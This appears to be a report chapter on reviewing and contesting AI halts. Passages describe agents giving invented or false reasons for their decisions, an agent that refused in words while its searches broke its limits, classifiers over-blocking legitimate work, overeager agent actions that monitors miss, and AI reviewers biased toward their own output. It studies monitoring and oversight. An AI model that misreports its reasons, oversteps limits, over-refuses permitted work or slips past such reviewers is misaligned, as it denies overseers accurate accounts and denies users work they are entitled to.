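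A provider can tell users roughly how often a type of halt is mistaken and keep detailed figures, such as how many dangerous requests would get through at each threshold, for the auditor. A user who knows that a filter is often wrong has good reason to ask for a review, and an overall error rate gives an attacker little help. The New Jersey Supreme Court counted performance figures among the basic information that Miles should receive.

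### A security researcher's halted test

Suppose a hospital hires a security researcher to check whether a repair to its booking system has worked. She delegates the test to an agent, which scans a copy of the system that contains no patient data and then writes a script to send a series of faulty login requests. A classifier stops the agent before it runs the script. The work is harmless, and the hospital has agreed to it in writing.

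As an ordinary user, she might receive this message:

> A cyber safeguard stopped your agent at 10:40, before it ran the login test. The results of the earlier scan are saved. You can ask for a review here, and a reviewer will answer by 14:00.

She can plan her day around that, but she can only guess what the reviewer will want to see. If the provider had verified her, the message could continue:

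> The safeguard stopped the script that sends repeated login requests. Our rule allows this test if the system's owner has agreed to it, and we have no record of an agreement for this address. You can upload one, or limit the test to a computer you control.

A genuine researcher would learn exactly what to do from this message, but a criminal would gain little because they would have to forge the hospital's agreement. The provider would need a second check to write such a message, as with the butterfly question.

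The reviewer sees the agent's instructions, the script, the classifier's score and the hospital's letter. She checks that the letter is genuine, confirms that it covers the address, and lifts the halt. The auditor looks at the case months later, along with many others. If reviewers lifted 150 of 200 similar halts, the auditor can ask whether a different threshold for verified researchers would have avoided most of them, and how many real attacks it would have let through.

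### Who bears the cost of secrecy

A strong objection to all this is that secrecy makes honest people suffer for the system's mistakes. Arteaga's experience supports it. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that after he won, prosecutors said they couldn't provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state. They had not made that argument in the appeal. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. His plea does not settle whether the match was right, and he never got the chance to test it.

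Other defendants have faced the same obstacle. Tamar Lerer, a New Jersey public defender, told the New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors tell defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves. Some companies also require their customers to sign non-disclosure agreements.

A vague notice can burden honest users even when the stakes are small. The classifier in the earlier example flags 95 dangerous requests and 999 legitimate ones. If each honest user loses an hour working out what went wrong, they lose 999 hours in total so that the provider can keep the details from the senders of the 95 dangerous requests. Attackers may also cope better with vague notices, because they can open several accounts and experiment, while an honest user may have one account and an urgent deadline.

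Those 999 hours could still be worth losing if the details would help somebody carry out a serious attack. The objection is therefore a good reason to make the provider bear more of the burden, since it chose the safeguard and benefits from keeping it secret, but not a reason to disclose everything. The provider could offer free and faster reviews whenever it withholds the facts, and it should not expect users to disprove a claim they can't see. The New Jersey Appellate Division took a similar view of Arteaga's case, placing the burden of getting the information on the state because the technology was new and untested.

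### Conditions for withholding

A provider should state its reason for withholding each detail. "We are not giving the classifier's score because it could help people evade the filter" is specific enough for somebody to challenge. If the provider doesn't state a reason for each detail, it can easily use a good reason for hiding one number to withhold the whole file.

If the ground for a refusal is a secret investigation, telling the user would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret. The provider should record the ground and tell only the independent person who checks the decision. The GDPR makes a comparable exception. Laws that restrict people's data rights should, where relevant, provide for telling them about the restriction, unless that would prejudice its purpose.

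Withholding also needs a time limit, which should depend on the ground for secrecy. An investigation might justify a week's silence, with a fresh decision before any extension. A classifier's threshold may stay sensitive until the provider replaces the classifier. Trade secrets and other people's data can stay sensitive for years, so their limit should be a date on which somebody reconsiders the decision to withhold them. When the time runs out, the provider should disclose the detail or persuade the independent person that the ground still applies.

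That person must be able to see everything, including material withheld from the user, and must have the power to order disclosure or lift the halt. A duty of confidentiality, like the one that binds staff at Europe's data protection authorities, makes this less risky for the provider. The person should hear from the user before reading the secret material and be able to ask further questions afterwards, which special advocates needed a court's permission to do. If the provider won't show this person the material, it should not be able to rely on that material to keep the halt in place.

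Reviewers must also have access to suppliers' records. A firm that builds a product on another company's model may truthfully say that it doesn't have the classifier's record, just as New Jersey prosecutors said they couldn't supply New York's records. The firm should therefore secure the reviewer's access in its contract with the supplier, before the first halt.

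## Recording the decision and testing the stated reason

A decision record is an account of a halt, made at the time and stored so that other people can reconstruct what happened. The statement of reasons tells an accounts clerk what she needs to do today. The record should let people who ask questions later, such as a reviewer, an auditor or a supplier who was paid late, check whether that statement was true.

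### Why the record can't wait

In the invoice case, the agent stops the €40,000 payment on Friday morning because nobody has confirmed the supplier's new bank details. At eleven, a clerk phones the supplier, gets the confirmation and notes it in the supplier's file. If the finance manager opens that file on Tuesday to find out why the payment stopped, she will see confirmed bank details and no reason for the halt, because the clerk's review changed the evidence the agent had acted on.

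The provider may also update the model over the weekend, or somebody may reword the payment rule. People judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. They see a halt as wise if it caught a fraudster but fussy if it delayed a genuine supplier, even if the agent had the same evidence both times. A record made on Friday morning can't include the outcome, because nobody knows it yet.

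Halts are also easier to lose than completed actions, because a payment that was never made leaves no trace unless the system creates one. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested an agent in a simulated Hong Kong asset manager that kept no log of the agent's searches. If a regulator had asked what the agent did last quarter, the firm could have produced only a folder of sent emails. The 219 ineligible contacts that the agent had found and discarded "existed only in a transcript nobody retained". A log would also have helped the firm by showing when a manager pressed the agent to go further and it refused.

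### What to record

Here is an invented record for the halted invoice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and exact arguments | Pay €40,000 to the account ending 4471, reference 2217, today |
| Authority relied on | The finance manager's instruction to pay approved invoices, and payment rule 6, which requires a call to confirm new bank details |
| Evidence seen | Wednesday's email, the old and new bank details, and a search of the call log that found no call. The agent did not open the signed contract. |
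| Versions | Payment agent 3.1, its language model and settings, and the payment rules of 1 September |
| Result and confidence | Paused at 09:12. The agent is certain that the log contains no call, and made no estimate of whether the email is genuine. |
| State of the work | The other 11 payments have gone out. This one has not, and the agent will not retry it without a decision. |
| Notice sent | Full text to the accounts team at 09:13 |
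| Later review | At 11:05 a clerk called the number in the contract and the supplier confirmed the details. The payment went out at 11:10. |

The first field should contain the exact instruction the agent sent to its payment tool, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. While testing his simulation, Voroshilov found that the search tool ignored misspelled field names. An agent that misspelled a name could ask for a filtered list, receive the whole database, and carry on as if the filter had worked. Its report would repeat the mistake, but a log of both the query and the result would reveal it.

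The evidence field should also mention any obvious source the system did not open, in this case the contract. If a classifier made the decision, the record should include the classifier's score and the threshold in force that day.

Naming the versions is useful only if somebody has kept information about them. Caputo proposes that government agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. He also argues that a large enough change to a model changes the rule it applies, and should require new process. A company could keep a similar file and refer to it in each record. If halts over bank details then double in the week after an update, an auditor can check the file to see what changed.

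Some products already store much of this. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not why. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also log users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the network connections that a filter allowed or blocked. OpenAI uses these logs to distinguish expected behaviour from honest mistakes and real threats. OpenAI's list of what Codex can log does not mention the notice sent to the user or the state of unfinished work, so a company relying on such logs may have to add both. The lists of recent denials that some products keep for overrides contain even less information.

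### Making changes and gaps visible

Somebody who made a bad decision may want to alter the record of it. The usual protection is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits. The clerk's call at 11:05 is then added as a new entry, and the 09:12 entry stays unchanged.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that logs every model call, tool call and safety decision and links them in a tree, so that the operator can trace a refusal back to the request that started it. In a trial with one operator over 19 working days, the system produced 24,035 log entries, or about 1,265 a day. At that rate, a reviewer needs good search tools as well as a complete log.

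Whoever controls the computer can still replace the whole file. Hashes make this harder. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing even one character gives a different code. If every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. The company should also send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Otherwise it could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash.

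A chain of records can't reveal a halt that nobody logged. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for signed refusal records that links each attempt to its outcome. If a log holds 1,000 attempts and 998 outcomes, an auditor can see that two outcomes are missing. This works only if the system logs each attempt before the safety check runs.

The August version of the draft, also titled *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), acknowledges that the method can't detect an AI system that bypasses logging entirely. An auditor can partly make up for this by comparing the log with records the company doesn't control, such as the bank's list of payments or the model provider's bills. The status page for *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* shows that the proposal is still an individual's draft, not a standard.

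### Access and privacy

The invoice record contains a supplier's bank details, an email and the name of a clerk. The reviewer needs to see all of this, but most of the clerk's colleagues don't need to see any of it. The system should log each time somebody opens the record, and the agent should be able to add entries but not remove them.

Hashes can reduce the amount of personal data in the record. The company could store only the hash of Wednesday's email and leave the email in its mail archive, where a reviewer can later confirm that it is the same message. But if the archive deletes the email, nobody can recover it from the hash. A hash also does little to protect something short, such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

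Prompts are harder to leave out, because without them a reviewer often can't tell whether the user authorised the action. But they may contain private information. Codex has a separate setting for logging prompts, so each company has to decide whether to log them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

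Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, as datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* summarises. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. The AI omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not.

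Even then, the Act will not guarantee a usable record of a halt. Article 12 does not expressly require the record to include the rule applied, the state of the work or the notice sent. An agent that pays a company's invoices is probably not a high-risk system. Six months may also be too short, for example if a supplier finds the late payment while preparing its annual accounts. It would be better to keep records until the time for complaints has passed, and the company should not delete a record once somebody has asked for a review. The omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a similar power to order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents.

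### When a model explains a stop it did not make

A good record shows what stopped and what the system had seen. It does not establish that the stated reason is the real one, which is most obvious when one component makes the decision and another explains it.

In the hospital example, a classifier stopped the security researcher's script. If she asks the conversational model why, it can read the conversation but not the classifier's reasons. It will probably look for something that sounds risky and answer that repeated login requests can look like an attack. That may be right, but the classifier might have reacted to one word in a code comment, and she can't tell whether the model is guessing or reporting the actual reason.

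Speakeasy's *Blocked tool calls get their own page the agent can reason about*, a release note from a company that sells software for controlling agents, describes a partial remedy. When the software blocks an action, it now tells the agent the reason, so that the agent can report that reason "instead of inventing one". Each block also gets a permanent page where people can rate the decision. The note gives no figures on how often agents had invented reasons. The agent's explanation also can't be more informative than the reason it receives. If the classifier supplies only "cyber", the model should repeat that and say that it knows no more.

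The decision record should therefore have separate fields for the output of the component that stopped the work and the model's later explanation. Otherwise, a guess the model made at 10:45 can become the official reason for a decision made at 10:40.

### What experiments have found

A model can also misreport its own decision. Researchers have known for several years that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear more directly on the reasons models give for refusing or rejecting something.

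*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons that models gave for refusing. About 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and 6% cited a policy. These shares varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. An ethical reason from Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about a particular case, because the model offers one nearly every time it refuses. The figures cover only the reasons the models wrote, which may not be what caused the refusals.

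*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested what causes refusals. Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer. The researchers cut this text off after each sentence and let the model continue from there ten times. If the model refuses in five of ten continuations when the text is cut just before a certain sentence, and in all ten when it is cut just after, that sentence probably led the model to refuse.

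They found that the written reasoning influences whether a model refuses. For the sentence-by-sentence test, however, they chose requests where the result varied between attempts but hardly varied once the reasoning was fixed. The reasoning was bound to matter in those cases, so the test can't show how often it matters in ordinary refusals. Most users also see only a short explanation afterwards, not the reasoning.

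*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) contains the closest test of a stated reason. Rastogi had small open models choose between several options with short profiles, then state what was missing from one they had rejected. For example, the stated reason might be that a film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile.

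Across three models and about 380 questions with four options, there were 25 cases where the model switched to the rejected option when given the missing fact but not when given the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The stated reason therefore seems to have had some influence on the choice, but in the other 350 or so cases both sentences led to the same result. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with the first three when they had six options.

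Rastogi's strongest result, which had nothing to do with reasons, came from the six-option version. Adding the irrelevant sentence to an option's profile led the model to choose that option more often if it was the rejected one than if the model had never mentioned it (36 cases against 9). The rejected option was often the runner-up, and almost any disturbance might push a runner-up into first place. So if a decision changes after an edit, the content of the edit may not be the cause.

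In a small pilot, about 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A reviewer can catch such errors without an experiment by comparing the stated reason with the evidence in the record. The pilot tested small models on trivia questions, so the percentage may be quite different for a leading model that halts a payment.

### Refusals as behaviour

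Voroshilov's simulation shows how a careful researcher can study refusals whose true causes are unknown. In it, an agent had to email quarterly results to existing professional clients who had agreed to receive marketing. A manager kept complaining that there were too few recipients but never gave permission to email anyone else.

Across thirty runs, Voroshilov collected 108 passages in which the agent refused to stretch the rules. In one it wrote, "The size of the database is not the relevant measure". In one run it cited Hong Kong's privacy law although nobody had mentioned it. Although the passages are articulate, Voroshilov treats them as "evidence of behaviour rather than of internal reasoning" and bases his claims on the logged actions.

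The logs show that his caution was justified. The manager complained three times in fifteen runs and six times in another fifteen. In all thirty, the agent made at least one search that dropped one of the limits. It then emailed people outside the limits in two of the runs with three complaints and four of the runs with six. Someone who read only the refusals would have thought it kept to the rules throughout.

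The firm was fictional, Voroshilov scored the results alone, and he sells advice on AI governance. These facts weaken his percentages more than they weaken the contrast between the agent's words and its searches, which anyone can check in the logs he released.

### A replay test for the invoice

A company that has kept a good record of a decision can test the stated reason by rerunning the case without the fact that supposedly mattered. Suppose a language model, rather than a fixed rule, decides whether to pay, and it stops the €40,000 payment "because the bank details changed". The numbers in this example are invented.

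The company loads the same version of the model with the same instructions and saved evidence. It connects the model to a dummy payment tool so that no replay can make a real payment. It then runs the case 20 times unchanged, and 20 times with the old bank details restored and the email about the change removed. The model halts in 18 of the first 20 runs (90%) and 17 of the second 20 (85%), so the stated reason had little effect on whether the model halted.

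Two more sets of runs help to interpret this:

| What the company changed | Halts in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Restored the old bank details | 17 |
| Edited the supplier's postal address | 18 |
| Cut the amount to €4,000, with the new bank details still there | 3 |

Changing the postal address serves the same purpose as Rastogi's irrelevant sentence. If that edit had also cut the halts to 3, the company would know only that the model reacts to almost any change. Because it didn't, the size of the payment looks like the main cause.

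If the stated reason is wrong, the clerk could spend the morning confirming the bank details, resubmit the payment and see it stop again. The halt may still be right, since another rule might require a second signature for payments above €25,000. In that case, the company should correct the reason it gave and tell her to get the signature.

A stated reason can fail the test and still be real. If the amount and the new bank details were each enough to stop the payment, restoring the old details would change nothing, because the amount would still stop it. The last row is evidence against that explanation here, since the model seldom halted even though the new bank details were still present.

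### The limits of replay

With only 20 runs of each kind, a standard 95% interval for the difference between 18 and 17 halts is wide, running from about 17 percentage points fewer halts with the new bank details to about 27 points more. The new details could still matter somewhat, but the halt did not depend on them. With 200 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 2 points fewer and 12 points more.

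The runs vary because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Voroshilov saw identical conditions produce materially different behaviour. Rastogi avoided this by making each model always choose the most probable next word, and all 1,264 unedited repeats then reproduced the original choice. A company that does the same gets more consistent results, but it is testing a system that differs from the one its staff use. Even if the model halts for the same reason in 18 of 20 replays, the original halt may have had a different reason.

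The provider may have retired the model by the time somebody complains, and a replay on its successor would test only the successor. The data may also have changed. A live search on Tuesday could find the clerk's confirmation, which did not exist on Friday morning. The replay should therefore use saved copies of everything the model read, which is another reason to store more than hashes.

The program that counts the results can be wrong too. In Rastogi's experiment, the first version misread 17.1% of the answers that could be checked, recording that the model had chosen the option it had just rejected. If this had not been corrected, the count of significant results would have been six instead of four. Somebody should read a sample of the replays before anyone relies on the totals.

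Users usually can't run the test themselves when a provider's classifier caused the halt, because sending twenty slightly different versions of a blocked request looks just like probing the filter for an attack and could get the account restricted. The provider or an independent auditor would have to run it. The effort makes sense for a suspended account or a recurring type of halt, but hardly for one blocked search.

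### Officials make up reasons too

People are also unreliable about their own reasons. Rastogi cites an experiment in which people chose a face and researchers then handed them a different one. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest justified a choice they had never made. A clerk who has to explain on Tuesday why she held a payment on Friday may likewise sincerely give the wrong reason.

Administrative law requires agencies to make reasoned decisions on a record, as Caputo describes, which gives a court something to examine besides an official's later account. The law therefore does not depend on officials having perfect insight into themselves. Caputo hopes that AI will help courts test an agency's assumptions and evidence instead of "merely confirming that a paper trail exists". The record of an AI halt could also be only a paper trail, even with all eight fields filled in.

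A company can run the same case through a model 20 times, each with no memory of the earlier runs, which is an advantage over a clerk. But a clerk may recall a phone call that she forgot to log, and she can lose her job for lying about it.

Neither account should settle a review. The reviewer should first check whether the rule and the saved evidence justify the halt, whatever the decider said about it. If rule 6 requires a call and the log contains none, the payment should stay on hold until someone makes the call, even if the model actually stopped it because €40,000 seemed like a lot of money.

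## Review while the task is waiting

A finance manager who reads the invoice record on Tuesday can work out whether Friday's halt was right, but by then it is too late to pay the supplier on time. Someone who reviews the halt on Friday morning can still get the payment out on time, though they have to decide faster and usually with less evidence.

The reviewer may confirm the halt, change it, or override it and let the action proceed. An override may correct a mistake by the system or respond to a fact supplied since the halt. The reviewer may also accept that the rule applies but set it aside, which requires authority over the rule. In the invoice case, a clerk can phone the supplier and record the answer, but only the finance manager can decide to pay without a call.

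### From the halt to a decision

A review of waiting work has six steps:

1. Leave the work in a safe state. The agent finishes or undoes the step it is on, then locks the halted item so that no colleague or second agent completes it in the meantime.
2. Choose a reviewer who can lift the halt. Somebody who can only forward the request adds delay.
3. Pass on the record, including the user's original instruction and the exact action.
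4. Set a deadline, and decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.
5. Limit any override to what the reviewer has examined.
6. Report the result to the agent and to everyone who heard about the halt.

The amount of the record that reviewers see makes a large difference to their decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's actions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent asks to send a file that it built several steps earlier from the raw invoice rows. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless on its own. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

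| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with earlier steps linked to their effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

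Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteers more information. Linking the steps probably helped too, but the estimated effect ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

For the fourth step, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling users what happens if they don't respond, and having the agent pause rather than proceed. Pausing is a sensible default for the invoice but would be a bad one for the pharmacy's repeat prescriptions, where the system might instead ring the duty pharmacist after an hour.

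### How Codex Auto-review works

OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April 2026. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. To do anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website, it has to pause and ask for approval. Previously, a person had to answer these requests or switch the restrictions off. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers them.

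According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript contains the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the main agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. Its policy, which companies can adapt, is to block actions such as sending private data to an untrusted destination or causing serious, irreversible damage.

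If the reviewer approves the request, the action runs. If it denies the request, it gives its reasons, and Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent can continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user.

Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and tells the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove that the action is unsafe. Users need to know the difference too, because a reviewer that ran out of time has not judged the action unsafe.

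The agent's current turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit stops an agent that mixes unacceptable requests with acceptable ones.

A user who disagrees with a denial can type "/approve" and choose the action from a list of up to ten recent denials. This allows one retry of that exact action in the same context, and similar actions later still need separate approval. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the information that the user approved it. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

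Auto-review therefore covers most of the six steps. However, a denial often goes only to the main agent, so the user may never learn of it. This matters little if the agent finds a safer alternative that works equally well, but more if the result is poorer.

### What OpenAI's figures show

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. They call it illustrative, since the proportions depend on the work and the settings:

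- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the 7 denials, Codex continued by a safer route.
- After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of 3. This is a large saving, provided that the reviewer's decisions are good.

OpenAI tested whether the reviewer was too strict by running it on requests that users had approved in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them and denied 0.9%. At that rate, if users would have approved all 720 requests in the snapshot, the expected number of denials is about 6.5, compared with the 7 in the snapshot.

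So the reviewer would have denied about seven actions even if users had objected to none of the 720. All seven denials could be false positives. They could also be dangerous actions that users would have approved without noticing the danger, in which case the reviewer was right to deny them.

User approval is a weak test of correctness because it treats every approval as right. Suppose users approve 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A reviewer that approves everything scores 100% on this test, while one that denies only the ten harmful requests scores 99%. To tell which is better, someone would have to examine the disputed actions without knowing what the user or the reviewer decided.

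OpenAI tested safety separately, mostly with artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, such as by weakening security or doing something irreversible. On a harder set, it denied at least one action in 96.1% of the dangerous sequences. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee, and their testers found cases in which it approved commands it should have stopped.

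### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature called auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. Claude Code can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without review. A classifier checks most other actions, starting with a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

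The second stage is in effect an immediate review of the first stage's halts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for both:

| | Fast filter alone | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 artificial ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

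Out of 10,000 legitimate actions, about 850 are halted by mistake, and the review lifts about 810 of those halts. It also lifts some correct halts, which more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user might have asked for a general tidy-up or approved a similar action earlier. Human reviewers should watch for the same mistake, because an instruction that mentions the work doesn't necessarily authorise the risky step.

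After a denial, Claude looks for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user must approve actions by hand. Approving the prompted action restarts auto mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can't change these limits. If a scheduled run reaches a limit with nobody to ask, Claude skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest, though Anthropic originally ended such runs. A firm that runs agents overnight therefore needs its own alert for blocked actions.

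The two products also differ in what they tell people:

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a denial | A rationale | Usually just the name of the rule |
| Reviewer gives no verdict | Reports a timeout separately from a denial | Blocks the action, and may leave it off the list of recent denials |
| After repeated denials | Ends the turn | Returns to manual approval |
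| Override by the user | One retry of one exact action | Normally one action, which the user must describe specifically |

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, argues that the only alternative to approving everything by hand is often an AI reviewer that users can barely control. Both companies now let users adjust the reviewer's rules, which partly addresses this problem, but few people are likely to do so until the reviewer first blocks something they wanted.

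### Human reviewers against the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, approving or rejecting Claude's requests. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

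Tiredness or habit seems to have played a part. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The two sets of decisions overlap as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They also approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that it blocked, or about 85%. If people reviewed halts this way, they would lift most of the correct ones.

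People would probably do better in a real review than the testers did. The testers saw a routine request with no sign that anything was wrong, whereas somebody reviewing a halt knows that the system has objected, and ideally why. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic sells the product that won, and the comparison leaves out how many legitimate commands each side would have stopped, which a fair comparison would include.

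People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but only 3% of requests for individual actions. Plans come up less often and give users something to form an opinion about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other studies also find that many approvals involve little or no review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak or absent user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules that told an agent when to ask them. The agent still took 148 actions that went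 too far, 133 of which the participants had personally approved.

A person should review only a few halts, and each should come with the evidence needed to decide. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox so that routine work never reaches the reviewer. The same applies to human reviewers. If an accounts team confirms a hundred payments a day and has never rejected one, the firm should exempt the safest payments from review and give the team more time for the rest.

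### Reviewers that repeat the first mistake

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may share the first system's errors. Suppose a model wrongly halts 100 legitimate tasks. If a reviewer errs independently in one case in ten, it confirms 10 of the halts. But if it shares the model's misunderstanding in 60 of the cases, it confirms those 60 and 4 of the other 40, and all 64 users are told that a second reviewer agreed.

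Asking the same model again in the same conversation is a particularly poor form of review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that they judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In a coding test, models scored a working patch higher than a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and 89% when the model rated the patch in the same reply that produced it. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

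These models judged actions, not decisions to stop. If the bias also applies to decisions to stop, a model would tend to defend its own, so a reviewer should at least start with a fresh conversation.

Using another company's model might help further. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Song worked alone and could not fully verify some of the earlier records, so the result needs repeating.

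Different models still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Song reports that on one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. As models improve, a second model may therefore become less useful as an independent check on the first.

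The evidence that models favour their own work is less consistent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. A company can't assume that a model from the same family will always agree, or that one from outside it will be independent.

The information a reviewer receives may matter as much as who built it. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so its judgment is based on what the agent did. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Without them, though, it sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. When a system halts a task, a good compromise is to have the reviewer examine the original evidence and reach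 a provisional view before reading that system's reason.

### Which refusals a user may override

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that refuses an order should justify itself, and that people should have the last word in at least some cases. They propose which refusals a user may override. The table gives their answers, with examples from their paper:

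| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Fetching a sandwich with a flat battery | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Crossing the road in front of a speeding car | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment | Endangering nearby workers | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | Taking a robot taxi off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical or antisocial | Sending phishing emails | Yes |
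| Illegal | Making an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficient | Cleaning a spill that another robot will clean later | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user has to show that they are authorised and accept liability for the result. If the refusal was on legal or ethical grounds, they must also understand which rule they are breaking and discuss the objection with the machine first.

The entry for illegal acts is the hardest to accept. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so a person who accepts the consequences should be able to use one to break a rule. Their most sympathetic example is a passenger who needs an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. But accepting liability for phishing emails does not protect the people who receive them. The victims may never find the user, and the user may have no money to repay them.

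*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* itself contains the best argument against this entry. It does not let users override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers can't consent to the risk. People who receive phishing emails can't consent either, so by the same reasoning users should not be able to override a refusal that protects them.

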